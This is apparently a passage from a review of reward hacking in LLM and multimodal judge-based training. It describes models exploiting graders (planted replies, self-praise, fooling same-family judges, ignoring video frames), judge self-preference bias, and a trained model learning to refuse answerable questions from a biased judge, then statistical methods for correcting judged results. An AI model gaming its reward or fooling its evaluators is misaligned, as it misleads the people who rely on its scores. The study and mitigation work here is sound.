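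The trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such replies on its own (19 of 174,760 responses), and three control runs of 300 steps showed no exploitation. The researchers therefore planted the replies in the model's fine-tuning data at different rates. The model then exploited the grader in 12 of 33 runs. The first reply it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six of them.

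In these runs, planted replies made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which is unrealistic. But the prediction also held in all six runs where the researchers planted only two kinds of reply, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a reply that the judge accepted more often.

Models exploited the judges only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, the judges passed most responses, so a worthless reply that passed scored barely above its group's average. On hard problems, such a reply received about 2.6 times the advantage. The mix of sources also differed between hard and easy problems, which may explain some of the difference in exploitation.

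Whether training exploits a judge also depends on the judge's quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school arithmetic with judges that had no reference answers. The table shows what happened to a 0.5B model over 150 steps with three of these judges.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
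| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The strongest of the three judges prevented the collapse but didn't improve the model's arithmetic. As a control, Wang also trained on the true answers. This raised a 1.5B model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that model could improve with training, although it didn't under the judges. The 0.5B model showed no clear gain even with the true answers, so its failure to improve can't be attributed to the judges, although its losses can.

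### Does a reliable verifier make visual evidence safe to reward?

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* claims that rewarding visual evidence increases hacking when the evidence is checked by keyword matching, but reduces it when the evidence is checked by a capable MLLM. To test the MLLM check, the researchers trained a model on chart questions and had Qwen3-VL-235B judge whether each response was grounded in the image. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%.

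The comparison changes both the task and the verifier. The keyword result comes from the questions about whether to answer or refuse, where the rate rose from 25.5% to 27.7%. Needless refusal was a major problem on those questions and probably a minor one on charts. Running both verifiers on the same questions would have isolated the verifier's effect.

The measurement also appears to be circular. According to one appendix, Qwen3-VL-235B served as the oracle only in evaluation and "never during training". But the appendix on rewards and the main text both identify it as the source of the chart reward, and the paper names no other judge for the hacking rate on charts. A model trained on rewards from Qwen3-VL-235B would be expected to score better when Qwen3-VL-235B is also the judge, whether or not its answers had improved.

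The fall is also small. The paper doesn't report how many questions the chart test has, but if it has 320, the fall would be about five responses.

A text-only study offers a fairer test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using rubrics that listed what a good answer should contain. They changed only the verifier, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

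Every 25 steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the verifier had started to credit since the last check and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. These judges hadn't supplied the reward. On medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. This supports the idea that a better verifier reduces hacking, at least for text.

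A better verifier wasn't enough to prevent exploitation, though. Judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. The rubrics mostly rewarded an answer for including things, so the verifier could apply them correctly and still reward a worse answer.

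Checking visual evidence by meaning instead of keywords can also cause problems. *Perception-R1* (2025) used a language model to check whether responses reflected a list of visual facts. Adding this check directly as a reward made the responses more repetitive and harmed the trained model's reasoning, so the researchers added a penalty for repetition.

### A relative as the oracle

All the hacking rates in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* come from Qwen3-VL-235B's judgments, which no human checked. The trained models belong to the same family, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that the family's small models were distilled from stronger ones, so Qwen3-VL-235B may miss some of the same errors they do.

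In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several reference pictures, Qwen3-VL-32B agreed with people on 80% of yes-or-no decisions (κ = 0.47). The oracle is a larger model from the same family and has a different task, so its agreement with people could be higher or lower.

Like any judge, the oracle can err often and still rank the rewards correctly, provided it errs at the same rates under each. The comparison fails if training on one reward makes the model's failures harder for the oracle to detect, for example because the model learns to fluently describe things that aren't in the picture. The oracle would then detect less hacking under the reward that caused more of it.

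The large drop from the outcome-only to the answer-aware reward probably reflects a real improvement, because even an imperfect judge can easily recognise a needless refusal. Differences of two or three points are much less certain.

Another problem with the before-and-after scores is that the oracle's prompt identifies which response comes from the baseline and which from the trained model, and always shows the baseline first. Any bias toward the first response, or toward a model described as trained, would affect both the reward-oracle gap and the worse rate. Hiding the labels and swapping the order would have been an easy fix.

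### Correct answers that don't depend on the image

A model trained with a grader that always judges the final answer correctly may still not learn to examine the visual input. Wang and colleagues note in their survey that a reward that checks only the answer gives a lucky guess the same score as careful reasoning.

*When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) followed this process during training. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct learned to answer questions about videos, with 0.9 points for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The 640 multiple-choice test questions were about the order or progress of events. At various points in training, Xu shuffled the frames of each test video and measured how many of the model's answers stayed the same.

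For the first 16 training steps, about 75% to 78% of the answers stayed the same when the video frames were shuffled. The share then jumped to about 91% within roughly a dozen steps, and a second run with a different random seed followed almost the same path. Even before the jump, the model had relied little on the order of the frames. The test can't show that the model stopped using the video altogether, because shuffling leaves every frame intact and a single frame is sometimes enough to answer the question.

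Xu then added a penalty for correct answers that survived shuffling. The table shows the results late in training. The last column is the difference between the previous two columns.

| Strength of the penalty | Answers unchanged by shuffling | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged | Correct but changed by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
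| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

With a penalty of strength 1, the unchanged share rose to about 89% and later fell to 67%. A penalty of strength 2 suppressed this behavior earlier.

Accuracy fell too. Xu suggests that the penalty removed answers that had been right only because of the shortcut. Another possible explanation is that the reward formula favored wrong answers on questions that a single frame can settle. At strength 1, a correct answer that survives shuffling earns 1 − 1 = 0 points, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. At strength 2, the correct answer earns −1. Correct answers that survive shuffling would have earned more than wrong ones only if the penalty had been below 0.9.

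The last column shows that the share of answers that were correct only with the frames in order rose from 4% to 17%, which may be a benefit. But the penalty and the test use the same kind of shuffling, so the model could have learned to change its answer whenever a video looks scrambled. That would improve the test result without improving the model's understanding of the events.

Xu also started the penalty at different times, always at strength 1 and for 50 steps. The unchanged share fell to 60% when the penalty began before the jump, but stayed between 78% and 88% when it began afterwards. Starting the penalty early looks more effective, although the late run also began from a higher level. Fifty steps may also have been too few, because the run with the penalty from the beginning lasted 150 steps and did reverse. All these results come from one model, and Xu repeated only the run without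 a penalty.

A model can also improve on a visual benchmark without seeing any real pictures in training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models on geometry problems with every picture replaced by a plain grey canvas, then tested them with the real pictures. The 3B model gained 12.5 percentage points, compared with 23.8 when it trained on the real pictures. The 7B model achieved 78% of the gain it made when trained on the real pictures.

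Even with real pictures, long training could damage the model's ability to find things in them. Over 400 steps, the 3B model's score on the geometry benchmark rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but its score on a separate test of locating named points in plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

The researchers then designed questions that can't be answered without the picture, such as asking for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot without naming the point. The reward still checked only the answer and its format. The 7B model's accuracy on new, more crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. It reached 74% after 30 steps, while training on grey canvases for the same number of steps gave almost no gain. When the researchers added captions that answered the training questions, without changing the pictures or the reward, the gain shrank by nearly two-thirds.

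## Do judges favour models like themselves?

In several experiments described so far, the judge came from the same family as the models it graded. The evidence suggests that many judges favour such models, which would skew their scores even before any training. In the largest test on images, all twelve judges rated their own captions more favourably than the other judges did, but it is unclear how many points this adds to a caption's score.

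### Favouritism or better captions

A judge that gives its own captions high scores may be biased, or it may write better captions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested text models on questions with checkable answers. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, largely because those answers were better.

One way to separate a judge's bias towards its own family from the quality of that family's answers is to compare how different judges treat the same model's answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges Matters*, using text models from four families that judged one another's answers in pairs. Their first measure, which compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly reflected answer quality, with a correlation of 0.95. On that measure, the Qwen judge seemed to favour Qwen by 16 percentage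 points, and the Yi judge seemed to have no bias.

They then compared how different judges scored each family's answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the available points from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was 7.6 points for Qwen, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Not every judge favours its own family, though. A similar calculation in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed that a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than other judges did.

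### Philautia-Eval

For images, Chen and colleagues had reported a slight self-preference in GPT-4V in 2024. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, built a larger test that tries to remove differences in quality. Their method, Philautia-Eval, has three steps:

1. Twelve models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, which gives 54,000 captions.
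2. Every model scores every caption from 0 to 100, once with ten human-written captions for reference and once without. The prompt doesn't name the author. The roughly 1.3 million scores are averaged into two tables, one for each setting, with a row for each author and a column for each judge.
3. The researchers standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes harsh and generous judges comparable. They then standardise each row, to remove differences between good and bad authors.

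The diagonal of the final table shows how each judge rates its own captions. A positive value means the judge rates them more favourably than the average judge does.

The next table shows an example with three models and invented numbers. Each cell shows the average score, the value after standardising by judge, and the final value after standardising by author.

| Author | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
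|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 → 1.07 → **−0.24** | 62 → 1.34 → 1.33 | 80 → 0.93 → −1.09 |
| B | 82 → 0.27 → 1.06 | 50 → −0.27 → **0.28** | 70 → −1.39 → −1.34 |
| C | 70 → −1.34 → −0.87 | 44 → −1.07 → −0.53 | 78 → 0.46 → **1.40** |

Judge A gives its own captions 88, the highest score in the table, but the other judges also rank them first, so A shows no self-preference. Judge C gives its own captions only 78, but it ranks them second while the other judges rank them last, which suggests self-preference.

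The results for model B show that, with this method, one biased judge can make another look biased. After the first step, judge B rates B's captions lower than judge A does, but judge B's final value is positive because judge C rates them much lower still.

### Twelve positive values

All twelve diagonal values were above zero, with and without reference captions. The table shows the values that the paper reports.

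| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
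| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

If the twelve values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they would all be positive with probability 1 in 4,096. The values aren't fully independent, as model B shows, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The sizes are much harder to interpret. In a row of twelve, no value can exceed about 3.3, so InternVL's 3.02 is close to the maximum. InternVL's score for its own captions is therefore far from the other judges' scores relative to their spread, but the gap could be 2 points out of 100 or 20, because the last step divides by how much the judges disagree. For the same reason, a higher value with references doesn't prove that references made the bias worse, since the references may have brought the other judges closer together.

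The values also depend on which judges take part. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that it widened the range of scores in their row. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference rises from 0.49 to 0.93.

A more basic problem is that no people rated these captions, so the other judges serve as the standard of quality. If Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly detected details that smaller models missed, its higher scores for its own captions would still count as bias. In at least one case, though, Gemini was clearly wrong. Its caption described stacks of wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most judges scored this caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it 100.

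### Preference within families

Four of the models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) use Qwen language models. Nine of the 12 values for how these models rated one another were positive. Only one of the 495 possible groups of four had a higher count.

LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors, with values of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image features to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

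Shared parts and data are a plausible explanation, but Koyama and colleagues didn't test it. They could have, for example, trained two versions of a model with different connectors. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, and they couldn't determine why because GPT-4o's design and training data aren't public.

### Why a judge might prefer its own captions

Koyama and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a model writes text it finds probable and also gives higher scores to probable text. They didn't measure this, but Awuni and colleagues did for text. The judges in Awuni's study assigned about twice as much probability per token to answers from their own family. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This is an association, since text the judge finds more probable might also be better by its standards. A direct test would change how probable an answer is without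 changing its quality.

A model might also misread an image the same way when writing a caption and when judging one. Gemini's beekeeper may be an example. *To What Extent Does MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibit Cross-Model Preference Bias?* (2026), a later presentation from the same lab (Semantic Machine Intelligence Lab., Keio Univ.), reports that self-preference rose from 0.95 on simple images to 1.70 on complex ones. The lab counted an image as complex when people's captions of it differed. The lab suggests that complex images offer more things to focus on, and that a model prefers captions that focus on what it would have chosen. Shared hallucinations may contribute too.

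This would matter less if a judge were equally lenient when another model made the same mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility on text in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* When a judge preferred its own worse answer, they replaced that answer with another model's bad answer to the same question. Only 51% of the earlier self-preference findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own worse answers with a probability of 35.3%, just 6.5 percentage points higher than for another model's bad answers. But the difference was 22.9 points for Gemma 2 9B on open-ended requests. Philautia-Eval does not include this comparison with another model's bad answers.

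Judges can favour a model's output without recognising which model wrote it, as the evidence below on trained models shows. Tests that reveal the author's name may therefore miss part of the bias. *Section 4b*, which summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling that model and Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript changed their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. This suggests that the label has little effect on their ratings, but it is little evidence of whether they prefer Claude's style.

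The twelve models in Philautia-Eval all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may be fairer, but greater capability alone doesn't guarantee it. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 text models using pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally. More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased.

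One-sentence captions also don't show how judges treat long answers, or how many leaderboard places the bias could move a model. For text, Awuni and colleagues found an average family effect of 6.7 points. This is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top-ten list from AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard scored by a language model. The family effect and the leaderboard gaps measure different things, so this is only a rough indication that the bias could change close rankings.

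### A panel of judges

Koyama and colleagues also built Pomms, a panel of judges whose score is a weighted combination of its members' scores. They added judges one at a time, choosing those that most improved performance. They then fitted the weights to human ratings of about 26,000 captions in the Nebula dataset, using Elastic Net, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights.

The table shows how agreement with people (Kendall's τ, adjusted for ties) and self-preference changed as the panel grew. Flickr8k-Expert is a second dataset that was not used in the fitting.

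| Judge or panel | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.561 | 0.615 | 1.08 |
| InternVL2.5-8B alone | 0.541 | 0.546 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 | 0.564 | 0.615 | 1.31 |
| + Eagle2 | 0.566 | 0.627 | 0.45 |
| + LLaVA-OneVision | 0.566 | 0.606 | −0.19 |
| + DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.564 | 0.590 | 0.15 |
| + Qwen2.5-VL | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.52 |
| + Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.42 |

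The researchers chose the five-judge panel because its self-preference was closest to zero. Its members gave their own captions an average value of 1.80, while the panel as a whole gave the same captions 0.07. The panel agreed with people about as much as GPT-4o did on Nebula, but its agreement was 0.025 lower on Flickr8k-Expert. The three-judge panel looks like a better compromise, since it agreed with people more than GPT-4o did on both datasets and still had much less self-preference.

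Combining judges dilutes individual biases. If InternVL overrates its own captions by 10 points and has a fifth of the weight, the panel overrates them by only 2. But the panel's low score also comes partly from the measure, which defines zero as the average judge's opinion, so any panel that combines many of the judges will tend to score near zero. If all twelve judges preferred machine-written captions to human ones, the panel would too, and Philautia-Eval wouldn't detect it.

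Panels also lose accuracy when their members make the same errors. In Kohli's tests of nine text judges, fitted weights and other aggregation methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even with access to the correct answers. On one dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel.

The choice of panel members matters too. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a family-balanced panel with one in which one judge came from the same model family as one candidate. Some of these changes may be due to general instability, since their judges reversed more than half their verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

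### Training can make a model more like its judge

A fixed bonus for the judge's own family would distort a leaderboard but have no effect on GRPO, because all the answers in a group come from the same model and would all get the bonus. A preference for the family's style can affect training, because some answers in a group are closer to that style than others.

Text experiments show that training a model on a judge's outputs can make the judge favour that model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini 1.5 Flash's, then had both teachers judge the two students' answers against each other. On average, each teacher gave its own student a win rate 23.6% higher than the mean of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If the mean was 50%, the student's own teacher would give it about 62% and the other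 teacher 38%. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the teachers, there was almost no effect.

The preference extended to related judges. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students instead, the figure was 8.9%. The judges were poor at identifying their own students' answers. In a later test with GPT and Gemini judges, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the effect from 17.5% to 9.0%. Style therefore seems to matter more than whether judges recognise their students' answers.

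Training on a teacher's choices between pairs of answers, which is closer to training on a judge's scores, produced a smaller effect of 5.2%. Reinforcement learning can still pass a judge's preferences on to a model. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained text models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with language models as judges. When the judges rewarded long answers, the trained models wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

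Judges' biases about particular subjects also spread to the models trained on their verdicts. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent this, because the judges shared the bias, and the models trained on their vote refused 85% to 95% of these questions.

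For images, the claim that training on a judge's scores increases family preference is still an inference. In the captioning runs described earlier, captions moved toward each judge's preferred length, but the researchers didn't test whether related judges came to favour the trained models. Koyama and colleagues didn't train any captioning models.

A model that learns to fool a judge from its own family may also fool judges from other families. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B both answered school arithmetic problems and judged the answers. In three of five runs, its pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. When the researchers rechecked answers from those runs with a separate Qwen3-4B judge, that judge's false pass rate rose from 35% to between 62% and 64%.

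## How can a judged result be checked or corrected?

The easiest checks rerun the judge on altered inputs to test whether its scores change in response to things that shouldn't affect them. Measuring the size of a score's error requires human labels on the optimised outputs. Statistical methods can combine a few hundred of these labels with thousands of the judge's verdicts, but the labelled outputs must be of the same kind as the judged ones, because optimisation changes which mistakes the outputs contain.

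### Cutting the suspect passage

If a model has learned to praise its own answers, a developer can delete the praise and have the judge score the answers again. In the self-praise experiment described earlier, the over-trained model scored lower than the normally trained one after this was done. The check requires only a second round of judging.

Two controls make the result easier to interpret. One is to cut an ordinary passage as long as the praise, in case the judge scores longer answers higher. The other is to add the praise to the original model's answers. Suppose the original answers score 6.0, the trained ones 7.5, and the trained ones without praise 6.1. If adding the praise raises the original answers to 7.4, the praise accounts for nearly all of the trained model's gain.

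Graders can also routinely remove such passages. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had a language model link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list reasons each link might be invalid. The training grader read the whole response, so honest self-criticism could lower the reward. To measure true quality, the researchers had another grader score the chain with all the commentary removed, and scored the self-criticism separately.

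The removal test only works on habits that somebody has noticed and can separate from the rest of the output. Nobody can cut the over-saturation out of a picture, and deleting praise doesn't reveal a visual error that the judge overlooks.

### Swapping or blanking the image

The image-swap test described earlier can also check a particular result. The developer compares two models' scores with the right images, then with unrelated ones. Suppose a trained model leads the original by 7.2 to 6.0 with the right photographs and by 4.1 to 3.0 with the wrong ones. The lead barely shrinks even though the wrong photographs can't support either model's answers, so it probably comes from the writing. A lead that disappears with the wrong images is less informative, because a judge that gives every answer the minimum score when the image is wrong would remove any lead, whatever its cause.

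When a judge receives several images, hiding all of them may not be enough of a check. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested open models on questions about several images, showing them no images, one image or all the images. Its recovery ratio is the accuracy gain from one image divided by the gain from all of them. If accuracy is 30% with no images, 50% with one and 55% with all, the ratio is 20/25, or 0.8. Even on questions that required more than one image, most of the wrong answers repeated an answer the model had given from a single image. *ASTERISM* did not test judges, but a judge that compares an edited picture with the original might have the same weakness.

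A judge can pass all these tests and still be wrong. In the best-of-16 experiment, the MLLM judge accepted a picture with the mouse inside the bowl instead of beside it, a mistake a judge can make even when it uses the image.

### A judge of a different kind

Bhatnagar recommends using a final judge that differs in kind from both the training reward and the model that picks the images. Choosing a judge from a different model family isn't enough, because that judge may miss the same mistakes. A panel has the same problem when its members share errors.

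A judge that meets both conditions can be hard to find. In Bhatnagar's experiment, the MLLM judge resembled the picker, the detector judge resembled the reward, and the two judges erred in opposite directions.

Such a disagreement is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how large the true gap is. Averaging the two judges would have put the selected images 5.2 points behind, close to the 5.5 that people found. That match was luck, because in the second human check the same average would have given a gap of about 3.4 points, while people found 6.5.

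### A second measure during training

Developers can also record a measure that isn't part of the reward and see whether it keeps rising with the reward. The most useful measures are often simple statistics, such as the average length of a response, the share of answers that mention their own accuracy, or the share of images that contain people. A sudden change in one of these doesn't prove hacking, but it shows which outputs to read. A score from another preference model is a less reliable check, as PickScore's mixed record with image generators showed.

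*Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) tracked hallucinations during training. Its reward model, PERCEVAL, marks the parts of a response that contribute to a hallucination, and training reduces the advantage of only those parts. The hallucination curve fell, then levelled off. The researchers take this as evidence against serious reward hacking, because a model learning to exploit PERCEVAL would have kept lowering the curve.

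That reading is debatable, because a continuing fall could be real progress. If the curve counts only the hallucinations that PERCEVAL detects, it could also level off after the model has learned to make errors that PERCEVAL misses. An independent count, even on a small sample, would help tell these cases apart.

### Human labels on the optimised outputs

The most expensive check is to have people label outputs from the trained model or the selection procedure. The sample should be random, and the labellers shouldn't know which system produced each output.

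A human check should also include outputs that the judge rejected. Before the main test, a person checked 50 of Bhatnagar's images that both automatic judges had passed, and all 50 were correct. This suggests that false passes are uncommon, although up to about 6% of passed images could still be wrong. But checking only passed images can't show how many correct images the judges reject, which turned out to be the detector judge's main problem.

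Small samples can easily miss a real difference, and halving an error bar takes about four times as many labels. In the human comparison Bhatnagar originally planned, which covered only 80 prompts, the selected images were 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 8.8 behind to 6.3 ahead. The gap became clear only when people judged images for all 398 prompts.

Human labels have blind spots too. Labellers who are asked only whether an image matches its prompt may pass the unrequested people described earlier.

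### Correcting the pass rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting a judge's pass rate with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Let p be the share of outputs that the judge passes, s its sensitivity (the share of correct outputs that it passes) and f its false pass rate. If t is the true share of correct outputs, then

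p = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false pass rate of 0.3 would pass 60% of a model's outputs if half were correct. The formula corrects the 60% to (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. Without the correction, this judge overrates any model whose true rate is below 75% and underrates any model above that, so it makes models look more alike than they are.

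People have to label some outputs to estimate s and f, and the error bar has to reflect the uncertainty in both. If the judge scores n outputs, and people find m₁ correct and m₀ wrong outputs in the labelled sample, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Dividing by (s − f)² greatly increases the uncertainty when the judge is poor at telling right from wrong. For example, a judge might have a sensitivity of 0.950 and a false pass rate of 0.347, and have scored a huge number of outputs, 70.3% of which are correct. With 200 random labels, the 95% error bar on the corrected rate is about ±7.3 points. The average of the same 200 labels alone would have an error bar of ±6.3 points.

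The correction can be worse than not using the judge at all. Lee and colleagues derive that, for a judge equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, the correction helps only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time and the true rate is near enough to 50%. On chatbot comparisons with human votes, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough for the correction to help, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

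Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot batch, then using the remaining labels to estimate whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty. In the example, that is the false pass rate, because only about 59 of the 200 labelled outputs are wrong.

### Error rates from other outputs

Reusing old labels would make the correction much less work. Lee and colleagues show that this works even when the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but optimisation can change those rates.

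The best-of-16 experiment shows how much this matters. The judge passed 77.1% of the selected images, with a sensitivity of 0.950. Suppose a developer had labelled only the trained generator's images, where the false pass rate was 0.188. The corrected rate for the selected images would be

(0.771 − 0.188) / (0.950 − 0.188) = about 76.5%

People found 70.4% of these images correct, so the correction removes less than a tenth of the error. With the false pass rate for the selected images themselves, the result is

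(0.771 − 0.347) / (0.950 − 0.347) = about 70.3%

The close match shows only that the formula needs error rates measured on the right outputs. It doesn't validate the method, because the error rates come from the same human labels as the 70.4%.

Applying the trained generator's error rates to both generators also ranks them incorrectly. The corrected scores are 76.5% for the selected images and 75.9% for the trained generator's images, so a developer would report the wrong winner even after the correction.

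Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme failure with text models. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge. PPI++ is a version of prediction-powered inference, explained below.

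| Method | Biology (true lead +4.8) | Mathematics (true lead +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Formula, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the mistake more than twice as large. The gap between sensitivity and false pass rate was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

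In mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models didn't differ clearly, but using the same rates for both still produced a confident lead for Qwen when it had almost none. Fiedler therefore treats a small difference in error rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing them safely.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes the assumptions by including the judge's true and false pass rates in the estimate and letting them vary between groups of outputs. This could help when a judge is bad at checking positions but good at checking colours. Labels from the optimised outputs would still be needed, because selection or training can change the false pass rate within each group.

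*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect measurements instead of using human labels. The method assumes that the measurements' errors are independent, given the true answer and features such as difficulty. MLLM judges that miss the same selected mistakes would probably violate this assumption, and the paper recommends human labels when researchers can collect them.

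### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The judge scores a large set of outputs, people label a random sample from the same source, and the estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

Suppose the judge passes 77.1% of 10,000 selected images, and people label another 400 chosen at random from the same procedure:

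| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say correct | 266 | 14 | 280 |
| People say wrong | 42 | 78 | 120 |

The judge passed 308 of the 400 and people passed 280, so the average difference is −28/400, or −7.0 points. The estimate is 77.1 − 7.0 = 70.1%.

The variance has one part for each sample:

variance of the judge's verdicts / 10,000 + variance of the differences / 400

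The first part is 0.771 × 0.229 / 10,000, or about 0.00002. The difference is −1 for 42 images, +1 for 14 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.135. Dividing that by 400 gives about 0.00034 for the second part. The 95% error bar is 1.96 times the square root of the total, or ±3.7 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 70.0% ± 4.5 points. Matching ±3.7 points without the judge would take about 590 human labels.

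If the judge is poor, the differences can vary more than the human labels do, and the plain method then gives a wider interval than the labels alone. PPI++ fixes this by weighting the judge's contribution to minimise the variance. In this example the best weight is about 0.68, which narrows the error bar to ±3.4 points, about what 680 human labels alone would give.

Both versions require a random sample. If the 400 labels came from an easier set where 90% of the images were correct, the same judge would be slightly too strict on them, and the method would raise the estimate from 77.1% to about 78%. The formula in the previous sections would still work, because it uses the error rates instead of the average difference. Neither method works if the kinds of wrong output change, so it is safest to sample from the outputs under test.

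### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. In the example above, ρ² is 0.43, so 400 labels could never do the work of more than about 700, however many images the judge scored.

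The limit is tightest for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

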